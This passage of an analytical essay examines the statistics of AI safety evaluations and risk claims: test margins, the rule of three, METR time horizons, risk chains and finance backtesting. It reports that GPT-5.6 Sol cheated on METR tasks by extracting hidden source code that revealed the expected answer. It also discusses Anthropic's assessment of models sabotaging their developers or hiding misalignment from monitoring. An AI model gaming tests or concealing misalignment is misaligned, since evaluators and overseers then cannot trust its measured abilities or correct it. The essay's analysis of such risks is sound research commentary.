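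So a developer that had chosen a margin of half a point could narrowly claim that Opus 4 with safeguards was no worse than Sonnet 3.7, but not if it had chosen a quarter of a point. If the ± figures are standard errors, the interval reaches 0.77 points and the model fails at either margin. An increase of half a point would mean nearly 50 percent more harmful replies than Sonnet 3.7 gave. The choice of margin is therefore a judgement about acceptable harm, which the developer has to make rather than a statistician.

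Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a gradual rise in the harmful rate. If the rate rises by half a point in each of ten successive releases, every release can pass the test, given enough data and a margin slightly above half a point, even though the total rise is five points. Developers can avoid this by comparing every new model with the same early one.

### When a test finds no failures

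Safety testers often see no failures at all. Suppose a model refuses all of 300 harmful requests. The failure rate in the sample is zero, but the true rate may not be. If each request independently has a chance p of getting a harmful answer, the chance of seeing none in n requests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

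1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p.
4. So n × p ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

If a model doesn't fail on any of n test requests, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 requests without a failure, the developer can rule out rates above about 1 percent, but not a rate of 0.5 percent, which may still mean many failures once millions of people use the model. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 requests without a failure. One failure in 300 requests would raise the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 percent.

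The rule depends heavily on the requests being independent. Suppose the 300 requests are 30 basic requests, each worded ten ways. If the model always treats the wordings of a request alike, the developer has effectively run 30 trials, and the upper limit is 10 percent. If the correlation between wordings is 0.5, the formula for grouped questions makes the 300 requests equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the limit is about 5.5 percent.

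Testers can't estimate this correlation from a clean result, because every answer is the same. They have to estimate it from earlier models that sometimes failed, or assume the worst case. The same limitation applies to the clean results of GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 on AISI's 100 simulated hacking challenges. If a model behaves the same way on every run of a challenge, the upper limit is 3 percent no matter how many times AISI ran each one.

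Failures may also cluster in situations the test left out. If a model fails only when someone writes in a language the testers didn't use, 30,000 English tests without a failure put no upper bound on that failure rate. A determined attacker will look for such gaps, so their requests won't resemble random draws from the test.

Fixing failures can break independence too. A developer might find three failures in 300 requests, train the model to refuse those three, and run the same 300 again without a failure. The rule of three doesn't apply to the second run, because the developer changed the model to pass it. To use the rule, the developer would need to test the model on 300 new requests.

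### Tests that models outgrow

Intervals can also widen as models improve, even if the test stays the same. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the results,

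chance of success = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)) ),

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent.

The first four rows below come from the 228-task set that METR (2026) introduced in January. The Opus 4.6 estimate comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the GPT-5.6 Sol estimates from a June evaluation by METR (2026).

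| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 | 3.5 |
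| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 | 161 |

If the threshold were a 24-hour horizon, METR could have ruled out that Opus 4.5 had reached it, but not that Opus 4.6 had, even though the estimate for Opus 4.6 is only half the threshold.

The upper end depends on tasks that a model fails, and METR was running out of them. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To prevent this problem, METR had raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, which lowered the upper end for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Within a month, the upper end for Opus 4.6 was more than 4.4 times its estimate. In May, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

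GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem because it often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. A third estimate excluded those attempts, but this removed several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, mainly because of other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

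METR reached a similar judgement on Claude Mythos 5. In a June 2026 summary, METR (2026) reports that it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but failed to find one. METR thought the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fit the existing trend. For Mythos 5.2, METR relied mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly and cheaply, and on information from Anthropic. In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's judgements rest on trends and on information from developers, so they don't statistically rule out a capability, though they may well be right.

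The published intervals also leave out some sources of error. METR (2026) explains in a March note on its modelling assumptions that the intervals cover the choice of tasks, which often changes an estimate by a factor of two in either direction. But METR treats the human completion times as exact, although it had measured them for only five of the 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons without that assumption. The intervals widened by 14 percent, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast capabilities are growing than of whether a model has crossed a threshold set at a particular number of hours.

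Intervals this wide make it hard to tell successive models apart. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post from April 2026, predicted that METR's estimates would not show Claude Mythos to be significantly better than Opus 4.6. But overlapping intervals don't mean that two models are equal. In January, METR ran o3 on the same tasks with two different sets of testing software and got horizons of 94 minutes (49 to 171) and 78 minutes (39 to 150). Those intervals overlap almost completely, but when METR compared the scores task by task, it found a statistically significant difference.

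### Exploiting a wide interval

If the rules require proof of danger, a developer that wants to release a model can run a small test, which gives a wide interval, and report that the result was not significantly above the threshold. If the rules require proof of safety, the developer can lower the confidence level after seeing the result. For example, the model that completed 20 of 50 tasks has a 95 percent interval that reaches 53.8 percent, but its 80 percent interval stops at 49.1 percent. The developer could switch to the narrower interval and appear to rule out the capability without running another task.

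A developer can also repeat a test until the result is good. If a model's true failure rate is 1 percent, it has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 requests without a failure. A developer that runs five separate batches of 300 has about a 22 percent chance of at least one batch without failures, which it could report as if it were the only test.

Wide intervals can also help people who want a model to look dangerous. A company that wants to delay a competitor, or an official who wants to restrict a model for other reasons, can commission a ten-task test and truthfully report that it couldn't rule out the danger. A developer might also prefer to say this about its own model, because it makes the model sound powerful and avoids paying for a larger test.

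Small tests are also easier to influence. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks lasted between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for leading models in 2025. If a developer improved its model only on the subjects of those tasks, perhaps without meaning to, the model's horizon could rise much more than its general ability.

Testers should therefore write down the decision rule before anyone sees a result, including the threshold, which side has to prove its case, the number of independent tasks, the confidence level, and how they will treat cheating and failed runs. Choosing the number of tasks with the power formula prevents either side from gaining by making the test too small. If testers want the option of adding tasks after an unclear result, they should say so in advance and use a stricter confidence level each time they check the results. With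 two checks, for example, they could use 97.5 percent intervals instead of 95 percent.

Gekker and colleagues also want people to settle the threshold while they are designing the test, when a disagreement does far less damage than a dispute over the final result would. They recommend thresholds that are reasonably easy to measure, correspond closely to the feared harm, and let experts agree on whether a model has crossed them. Reed and colleagues suggest human expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk in biology and chemistry, since a model that scores clearly below experts is less worrying. Under the STREAM checklist they used, developers should also state which results would rule a capability in or out, and whether they registered those conditions beforehand.

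A fixed rule can become outdated if models improve faster than the testers expected. METR had a standard way of treating cheating before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but the resulting estimate still wasn't reliable enough to support a conclusion. The rule should therefore also state what happens when the test can't give an upper limit. A developer that has to prove safety would then have to either keep the safeguards on or build a harder test.

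## Turning test results into risk claims

Whether or not a developer has ruled out a capability, it still has to say what the result means outside the laboratory. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood. Most of the other inputs are assumptions, so the finance critique should apply here if it applies anywhere.

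### The chain from score to harm

A claim about deliberate misuse needs five inputs:

1. Capability: how much more often people succeed with the model's help than without it.
2. Users: how many people try, and how skilled they are.
3. Safeguards: how often the model helps them anyway.
4. Opportunity: whether they can get the materials, and whether anybody stops them.
5. Severity: how much harm one success does.

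The expected harm per year is the product of the five factors. A safety evaluation supplies the third factor. A dangerous-capability evaluation supplies only part of the first, because it measures what the model can do, not what a person achieves with it. If 10 percent of attackers succeed with the model and 8 percent would succeed without it, the model adds two percentage points to their success rate.

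Each link has to describe the people who got through the links before it. In the earlier example, 500 harmful requests a year, a 1.2 percent chance of compliance and a 10 percent chance of an incident gave 0.6 incidents a year. Suppose 450 of the requests come from beginners, who get past the safeguards 0.5 percent of the time and can use the answer 5 percent of the time. The other 50 come from experts, who get past the safeguards 7.5 percent of the time and can use the answer 55 percent of the time. The averages over all 500 requests are still 1.2 and 10 percent, but the expected number of incidents is

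450 × 0.005 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.075 × 0.55 = 2.2 a year.

Multiplying the averages understates the risk by nearly three-quarters, because the people who are best at getting an answer are also best at using it. Developers can avoid this error by doing the calculation separately for each kind of user.

### Three uncertain factors

Suppose a developer splits the chance of a serious incident next year into three factors. The best guess for each is 10 percent, and the developer is 90 percent sure that each lies between 2 and 50 percent. Multiplying the best guesses gives 0.1 percent.

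To see what the ranges imply, assume that each factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits a quantity that could be five times higher or five times lower than the best guess. The best guess is then the median, with the true value equally likely to be above or below it. The standard deviation of each logarithm is ln(5)/1.645 = 0.98. If the factors are independent, the variances of the logarithms add up, so the standard deviation for the product is 0.98 × √3 = 1.69. The median of the product is 0.1 percent, and

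- 95th percentile = 0.1% × e^(1.645 × 1.69) ≈ 1.6%;
- mean = 0.1% × e^(1.69²/2) ≈ 0.4%.

The mean is the right figure for weighing costs, and it is four times the developer's estimate. It is higher than the median because a product 16 times as high as the median adds 1.5 points of risk, while one that is one-sixteenth of the median removes less than 0.1.

The developer could have used single figures and still got the right average risk by multiplying means instead of medians. When factors are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Each factor has a mean of about 16 percent, and 0.16³ is about 0.4 percent. Jensen's inequality introduces no error here, because the product is linear in each factor when the others are fixed. Multiplying the most likely values would have been worse than multiplying medians, since each curve peaks at 3.8 percent and the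 product of three such figures is only 0.006 percent. Experts who offer a "best guess" rarely specify whether it is a mean, a median or a most likely value.

Independence is the assumption that most needs checking. All three guesses might rest on one belief, for example that beginners can't follow laboratory instructions. If that belief is wrong, all three are too low. The table shows the product for different degrees of dependence. A lognormal factor occasionally exceeds 100 percent, which is impossible for a probability, so the means are calculated with such values capped at 100 percent.

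| Relation between the factors | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.006% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms | 0.002% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 5% |
| Moving together | 0.0008% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 12.5% |

In the last row, all three factors reach 50 percent together, which gives a product of 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. The median is the same in every row, so a reader who sees only "0.1 percent" can't tell whether the mean is four times higher or thirty times higher.

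Yu and colleagues made the same slip in a real estimate of what a medium-sized platform running GPT-4 Turbo might pay each year over copyright. They used one value for each input: a 0.6 percent failure rate on a test, relevant requests in 1 percent of queries, a 0.2 percent chance that an infringement leads to legal action, 3.6 million queries a year, and $31,591 per case. The product is about $13,600, which they round to $10,000 and describe as an illustration. But they calculated the $31,591 as an average on a logarithmic scale, so it is closer to a median than a mean. They put damages two standard deviations higher at about $2.9 million. If damages are lognormal, those two figures imply a mean of about $406,000 per case, which raises the expected annual cost to about $175,000, 13 times the original. The inputs also imply only 0.43 cases a year, so the platform would pay nothing in roughly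 two years out of three.

A developer can also work out which inputs cause most of the uncertainty. The example with 0.6 incidents a year has two assumed inputs, the number of requests (100 to 2,500) and the chance of an incident (2 to 50 percent). The third input comes from the test, which found 12 harmful answers in 1,000, with a Wilson interval of 0.7 to 2.1 percent. If the assumed ranges are 90 percent ranges and all three inputs are lognormal and independent, each assumed input accounts for 48 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the result, and the test accounts for 4 percent. Under these assumptions, the expected number of incidents is 1.6 a year, and the chance that the true rate is below one a year, as the developer claimed, is only about 64 percent.

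### From test rates to deployment rates

The earlier comparison of self-harm and sexual content multiplied the failure rates of Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, by how common such requests are in real conversations. Yu and colleagues do this for four categories. The formula is (1 − refusal rate) × share of queries, and the results below are in harmful answers per million queries:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of queries | Result of the formula | Result printed in the paper |
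|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 | 10 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 | 70 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 | 11,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 | 1,200 |

The printed figures for violence and sexual content are both wrong, and correcting them reverses their order. A developer relying on the printed figures would work on violence first, although harmful answers about sexual content should be about six times as common.

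The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test requests in the same category. That is doubtful, because testers write requests that a model ought to refuse, while many real queries about sex or violence are harmless. The calculation also ignores severity, so it would rank sexual content far above self-harm even if one bad answer about self-harm could lead to a death.

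Yu and colleagues accounted for severity when they tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. They weighted each scenario by its urgency, then multiplied by estimates of how many teenagers use each product. For scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5 percent of the time, but the estimated burden of harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as high, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. A developer can therefore publish the same safety score as a competitor and still be responsible for much more harm. Some inputs, such as how often teenagers ask for advice each month, were assumptions, and the researchers present the results as a guide to priorities, not a count of people harmed.

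### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 requests, the rule of three excludes only failure rates above about 0.3 percent. Extreme-value methods can sometimes estimate lower rates. Hydrologists use them to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, by measuring how quickly floods become rarer as they get larger and extending that pattern to floods larger than any on record.

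Testers can do something similar with a language model:

1. For each request, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer instead of marking one answer as a pass or a fail. A model assigns a probability to every word or part of a word it might produce next, so testers can multiply these to find the chance of a particular harmful answer, even if that chance is one in a million.
2. They rank the requests from most to least risky.
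3. They plot rank against probability on logarithmic scales. If the riskiest requests lie close to a straight line, they extend it to the number of requests expected in real use.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 requests has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the tenth riskiest one in 100,000, and the hundredth one in a million. If this pattern holds, a set of requests ten times as large will include one that is ten times as risky. The riskiest of a million requests would then have a one in ten chance of a harmful answer, the second riskiest one in 20, the third one in 30, and so on. Together, the million requests would produce about 1.4 harmful answers on average. If the testers had collected one answer to each of their 1,000 requests, they would have seen no failures 99.9 percent of the time.

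The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If each tenfold increase in requests raised the highest risk only fivefold, the riskiest of a million requests would have a 1.25 percent chance of getting a harmful answer, but if it raised the risk fifteenfold, the chance would be 34 percent. Testers can check the method by fitting the line to 100 of their requests and predicting the highest risk among the full 1,000, but they can't check it for kinds of request that the test left out. Attackers search for the riskiest request on purpose, so they will find it much sooner than random users would.

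### From a survey to a probability of catastrophe

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which the health economist Alex Bates wrote for a 2022 essay contest, applied the finance critique to estimates of AI catastrophe. Bates started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which six things must all happen before AI permanently disempowers humanity. Carlsmith gave each one a single probability and multiplied them to get about 5 percent.

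Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six steps. The average answers ranged from 57 to 97 percent per step, and their product was 18.7 percent. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a random respondent's answer for each step and multiplied the six answers. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3 percent, and about 5 percent gave 50 percent or more. The geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale, was 1.6 percent.

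Low answers have a large effect because high ones can't compensate for them. Six steps at 60 percent each multiply to 4.7 percent. If one answer falls to 10 percent, the product falls to 0.8 percent, and raising another answer to 100 percent raises the product only to 1.3 percent.

Bates was right that a typical simulated world is much safer than 18.7 percent suggests, but the 1.6 percent figure does not correct the 18.7 percent one. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a 0.1 percent risk and one with a 40 percent risk. The geometric mean is 2 percent, but someone who doesn't know which world they live in faces a risk of about 20 percent. For independent draws, the ordinary average of the simulations should be close to the product of the averages, and Bates reports that this average stayed near the contest sponsor's own estimate of 15 percent. Bates also warns against putting much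 weight on the 1.6 percent.

Picking each step's estimate from a different respondent also assumes that optimism about one step is unrelated to optimism about the next. Suppose an optimist gives 10 percent for each of three steps and a pessimist gives 50 percent. If every simulation picks a respondent separately for each step, the average result is 0.3³ = 2.7 percent. The average rises to 6.3 percent if every simulation uses one person's answers throughout, because half the results are 0.1 percent and half are 12.5 percent. When Bates asked respondents directly for the overall risk, their average was 23.2 percent, above the 18.7 percent. This difference would be expected if some respondents were consistently pessimistic, but it could have other explanations.

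The most useful part of the essay is probably its search for the step that best separates safe worlds from dangerous ones. Bates found that this step was whether an AI system seeking power could go on to overpower humanity. Self-described experts put the probability at 76 percent on average, compared with 57 percent for all respondents, and this gap explained nearly all of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates.

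### Expert judgement and simulation

More recent proposals keep the simulation but make the expert judgements more disciplined. Touzet and colleagues review methods that combine roughly as follows. Analysts write out a scenario from cause to final harm. They ask experts for a range at each step and test those experts on questions with known answers. Then they run a Monte Carlo simulation, using a tool such as a copula to make related inputs rise and fall together. They update the model when new test results or incidents arrive.

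This corrects two weaknesses in Bates's survey, which collected single figures and treated the steps as independent. Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates for AI still tend to neglect dependence between probabilities. They also find that most researchers either write scenarios or estimate probabilities and seldom connect the two, so the factors they quantify are those that are easy to measure. No simulation can establish whether the experts' ranges are right.

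*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened, and that insurance underwriters then independently estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats. With enough rounds, it produces estimates for events that nobody had previously imagined.

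One precedent is American terrorism insurance. In 2024, the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and 100 pounds of TNT, set off at a named street corner in Atlanta in a light wind from the southwest. This detail lets an insurer look up which of the affected buildings it covers. But the request treated the attack as having already happened and asked only about losses, so it is a good precedent for estimating how severe an event would be and a weaker one for estimating how likely it is.

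The simplest model in the paper adds up losses over time,

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N is the number of catastrophes in the period and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes happen at a rate of 0.02 a year and cost $5 billion on average, the expected loss is $100 million a year, although 98 percent of years have no loss at all. A company could go many years without an incident and learn almost nothing about whether the expected loss is $10 million or $1 billion. Carpenter and colleagues think their process would also restrain pessimists, because a writer who has to spell out every step of a catastrophe gives underwriters more places to find it implausible.

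### Risk reports written in words

Developers' own risk reports mostly express risk in words rather than numbers. One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether a model might sabotage the company or otherwise act against its developers' intentions with catastrophic results. Its claims include that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated."

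A blog post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, shows that these words stand for terms in a chain. Anthropic splits the risk into three kinds of misalignment, and for each kind

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for a probability of at most 10 percent, and US intelligence agencies use it for 5 to 20 percent. Neither scale includes "somewhat likely", but 50 to 75 percent seems fair, which leaves 25 to 50 percent of the harm unprevented. For pervasive misalignment, multiplying the first and last terms gives zero to 5 percent on the climate scale and about 1 to 10 percent on the intelligence scale. The post reports finding no rating for the middle term, so readers can't calculate the full product.

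Words also hide how claims combine. Anthropic has four arguments for "very unlikely". Two of them conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Suppose these mean 25 and 40 percent, and that each argument starts from even odds. If the arguments are independent, their odds multiply:

1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/81, or a probability of about 5 percent.

That fits "very unlikely" on either scale. But if all four arguments fail under the same conditions, they are no stronger together than the best one alone, and the probability stays at 25 percent. The arguments do share a weakness. According to the post, many of Anthropic's claims rely on finding no evidence of misalignment, which is reassuring only if models can't hide it.

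Dependence matters in the other direction for the claim that Anthropic is likely to prevent harm from some less severe kinds of misalignment. According to the post, a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some would probably occur where Anthropic monitors, Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and it would probably then fix the problem. If each step has an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the chance that all four happen is 41 percent. To reach the 66 percent that "likely" requires on the climate scale, the steps need to average about 90 percent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, particularly doubts the detection step. Anthropic had run one evaluation 141,006 times with unintended internet access, and noticed only when problems at OpenAI prompted a review.

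Anthropic raised its overall rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By Mowshowitz's account, the individual claims still supported "very low", and Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. That reasoning is sound, because greater uncertainty can raise the mean risk even when the median stays the same. If the three factors with ranges of 2 to 50 percent had ranges of 1 to 100 percent, the median of their product would stay at 0.1 percent but the mean would rise from 0.4 to about 0.9 percent. If Anthropic had given its ratings as numbers, readers could see how much greater uncertainty had raised the estimate.

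Outside reviewers have to work with the same verbal ratings. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for that risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had extensive access to private data for the second review, so its agreement is some evidence for the rating. Still, a reader can't tell whether METR and Anthropic would have agreed on a number.

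Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks the discussion of how outside evaluators could audit such claims is premature, because no company has published claims that cover all the important questions. The conditions of some reviews also make claims harder to verify. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the August report, without wider access to the company's data. Anthropic could also have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing.

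### The charge of false precision

Replacing Anthropic's words with distributions might not be an improvement. Nawrocki complained that financial analysts had to make up their input distributions, and AI developers have even less evidence for theirs. Suppose two analysts agree that each of three independent factors lies between 2 and 50 percent. One uses the lognormal curve and gets a mean of 0.4 percent for the product. The other treats every value in the range as equally likely, so each factor averages 26 percent and the product averages 1.8 percent. The second estimate is more than four times the first, and no data favour either shape, so reporting either one to three decimal places would imply precision it doesn't have.

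Carpenter and colleagues describe a more basic difficulty. A probability distribution needs a list of possible events, and nobody can write that list for advanced AI. Doctors who test a new drug for liver damage know what liver damage looks like and only need to measure how often it occurs, but some of the AI events that matter may be ones nobody has thought of. Cotra adds that even a forecast for the next few months is hard to bound, because AI systems might suddenly speed up their own development. A distribution that reflected this uncertainty would be too wide to help much with decisions.

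One reply is to use bounds instead of a distribution. If 2 and 50 percent are the lowest and highest values that anyone can defend for each of the three factors, the product lies between 0.0008 and 12.5 percent, regardless of how the factors are distributed or related. That range is wide, but it is enough for some decisions. If a government would accept a risk of up to 15 percent, it needs no further research. If it would accept only 1 percent, it can work out what evidence would be enough. With two factors at 50 percent, the third would have to be below 4 percent. The developer can then look for a safeguard that achieves this without anyone having to agree on a best guess.

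A developer can also use scenarios, which describe how a particular attack would unfold and how much damage it would do, without estimating its probability. A hospital or a power company can prepare for a described attack more easily than for a percentage. Touzet and colleagues caution that scenarios without estimates can't support decisions about trade-offs, so scenarios work better for planning defences than for deciding whether to release a model. Touzet and colleagues also note that the nuclear and aviation industries combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for the worst events. An AI developer could likewise require two independent safeguards against biological misuse whatever the estimated risk, but developers don't understand how their models work well enough to offer the firm guarantees that engineers can give for a reactor.

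The third reply is to publish the evidence separately from the conclusion. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to release as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own views and judge the evaluators' work. Rival companies could also copy the safety methods that work. Some details would remain secret. For example, METR published its methods for investigating a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models, but not the prompts it used. In a chained risk model, this would mean labelling each input as a measurement, an estimate from related data or a judgement, so that nobody mistakes a judgement for a test result.

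Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the judgement either. If releasing a dangerous model would be 1,000 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, a developer that calls the risk "low" and releases the model has acted as if the chance of danger were below about 0.1 percent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that evidence about AI risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess, but that waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Developers and governments will therefore have to make many of these decisions before anyone has a well-founded distribution. The charge of false precision seems decisive against a single figure such as Bates's 1.6 percent, but much weaker against a wide range whose assumptions readers can inspect.

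## Whether stated ranges can be trusted

A reader can inspect every assumption behind a range and still not know whether it is wide enough. The usual check is a backtest, which compares earlier ranges from the same source with what then happened. If the source is well calibrated, about 90 percent of its 90 percent ranges contain the true value. Bank regulators have required backtests since the 1990s, and the record of distributions in finance is fairly discouraging.

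### Value at risk

Banks commonly describe trading risk with value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only a stated small share of days. A bank whose one-day 99 percent value at risk is $10 million expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100. The figure is only one point on the full distribution of gains and losses, so it does not show how large the loss on that one day might be.

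Suppose two banks each lose more than $10 million on exactly ten days out of 1,000. The first loses $12 million on each of those days. The second loses $12 million on nine of them and $400 million on the tenth. Both have a value at risk of $10 million. Expected shortfall, the average loss on the days beyond the cut-off, separates them:

- first bank: $12 million;
- second bank: (9 × $12 million + $400 million) / 10 = $50.8 million.

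The Basel Committee, which sets common standards for bank regulators, proposed moving to expected shortfall in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) and later adopted it. FindKnowDo's *Basel Committee Tightens Capital Requirements for Market Risk* quotes the official reason, "a more prudent capture of 'tail risk'". But Rowe, in *The white elephant of the trading book review*, called the Committee's central proposal little more than a costly distraction.

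The change makes no practical difference if losses follow a bell curve. The new measure, the average loss on the worst 2.5 percent of days, is then 2.34 standard deviations, and the old one, 99 percent value at risk, is 2.33. The change matters for a bank like the second one, whose rare losses are far larger than a bell curve implies.

### The Basel backtest

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) checks a bank's value at risk by counting breaches, the days when losses exceed it. Over a year of about 250 trading days, a correct 99 percent value at risk should be breached 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 times on average. Chance alone will produce more breaches than that in many years, so regulators sort the counts into three zones and multiply the bank's capital requirement accordingly. The multipliers below come from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS),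 which hosts the Committee. The probabilities come from the binomial distribution, assuming that breaches are independent.

| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the true breach rate is 1% | Chance if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.02% | 3% |

A bank in the red zone must hold a third more capital against its trading than one in the green zone. A count of five or six could come from either a good model or a bad one, so regulators place it in an amber zone and let the bank explain itself.

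The last column shows a problem for anyone who hopes to copy this method. Even with a full year of daily data, a model whose loss estimate is exceeded twice as often as the bank claims still lands in the green zone 44 percent of the time. Regulators now set capital by expected shortfall, but they still backtest by counting breaches. The worst 2.5 percent of 250 days is about six days, too few to check an average that one huge loss can dominate.

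### How the models fared in 2007 and 2008

In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before the Financial Crisis*, Federal Reserve economists O'Brien and Szerszeń (2014) studied the daily records of several large banks. Before the crisis, the banks' limits were highly conservative and were breached less often than the stated confidence implied, so a regulator looking only at that period would have found every bank's results acceptable. During the crisis there were far too many breaches, and they came in clusters.

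Clustering matters because a bank can survive a bad day more easily than a bad month. It is also a sign that the models adapted too slowly. Rowe credits the Basel review with recognising one cause. Banks estimated volatility from a moving window of recent market data, so after several calm years the window included only data from calm markets.

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that the firm was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." On a bell curve, a loss of even seven standard deviations should occur about once in three billion years of trading, which suggests that the curve was wrong. According to the commentary *Basel Committee's fundamental review of the trading book*, the Committee concluded that weaknesses in the system had left banks with materially too little capital behind their trading before the crisis.

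### Ranges that people state

Value at risk is the output of a model, but many of the ranges in a risk claim will come from people, who tend to make them too narrow.

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) measured how often stated ranges contained the actual result. Each quarter for ten years, a survey asked finance chiefs of American companies to predict the stock market's return over the following year. They gave a low figure, which they thought the return had a 1 in 10 chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding. Together the two figures make an 80 percent range. The actual return fell inside only 36 percent of the more than 13,300 ranges collected. The chiefs lowered the bottom of their ranges when markets were turbulent, but their calibration was worst in those periods. Those who were overconfident about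 the market were also overconfident about their own companies.

On a bell curve, a centred range that covers 36 percent of outcomes extends 0.47 standard deviations each way, and one that covers 80 percent extends 1.28. The typical range therefore needed to be about 2.7 times as wide.

The sample is smaller than it looks, because all the chiefs surveyed in one quarter were predicting the same return. But even if we count only ten independent years, well-calibrated forecasters would have less than a 1 percent chance of being right in four or fewer of them.

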